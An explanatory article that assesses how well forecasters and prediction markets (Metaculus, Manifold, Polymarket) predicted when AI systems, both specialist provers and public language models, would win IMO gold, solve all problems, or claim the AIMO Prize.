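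The forecasts for specialist systems were not far off. Epoch AI notes that Harmonic's Lean prover also solved five problems at IMO 2025. The 70% forecast for AlphaProof can't be scored, since Google announced a result for Gemini instead. The forecasters therefore erred mainly about language models, which they expected to trail the specialists by a year or more. The 60% forecast was for language models to solve three problems, but two companies' models solved five.

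Some low forecasts for AI matched the results. Before IMO 2025, Manifold traders gave an 11% chance that an AI would come first, and 26 students outscored the best AI. Manifold's market on whether a model published before the contest would win gold stood at 12%, and no public model came close to gold in MathArena's test.

Pessimists about cost were right for only a short time. One trader in a Manifold market about public models called a gold "super unlikely" because such a model would be too expensive for ordinary users to run without a fall in cost "far above any shift we have seen before". A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run on all six problems cost $3.23.

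### Forecasts made after the golds

After July 2025, forecasters knew AI could win gold, and the remaining question was when anyone could use a system that did. Their forecasts of this were much more accurate. The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had an estimate of 15 August 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron system, built on open models, earned its official gold in July 2026. Whether this satisfies the question may depend on how much of the system NVIDIA had released, and when.

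Forecasts on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) were just as accurate, but that also depends on the rules. An early group of 21 forecasters had a median of December 2025, with half of the probability between June 2025 and September 2026. After the golds, the Metaculus estimate was 7 July 2026. The December 2025 estimate was almost exact if a later attempt at the 2025 problems counts, because DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Public models won gold in July 2026, so the later estimate was almost exact if only a new contest counts.

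These forecasts were easier than the ones from 2021 and 2022 because the forecasters already knew that the ability existed and had to estimate only how long it would take to spread. They had also seen earlier abilities spread.

Real-money prediction markets kept the old conditions. Polymarket's question for the following year, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, used the same two bodies as its sources. "Yes" shares traded at 82 cents at one point, although those in the 2025 version had ended near zero under the same rule. Trading had totaled only about $6,000 by then, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion.

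Other forecasts estimated when the $5 million main AIMO Prize would be won. Winning it requires a publicly shared model and a gold-level result in a competition that the prize's organisers approve, so an IMO gold alone is not enough. In Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), a forecast from before the end of 2025 gave a 17% chance that the prize would be won in 2025, 32% in 2026 and about 36% in 2028 or later.

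In July 2026, several public models solved all six problems. The main forecasting questions about 2026 were about gold, so they didn't cover how well the best models would do beyond that. Epoch AI's writer came closest, saying before the 2025 contest that a language model would solve one of the hardest problems "maybe next year."

The nearest forecast for full marks was a Metaculus question about the Putnam. Its 48 forecasters gave January 2028 as the likely date for an AI able to get a perfect score, with a range from March 2026 to 2035. AxiomProver solved the whole 2025 Putnam before that range began, but it needed extra days, so its result would not count under a strict reading of the question.
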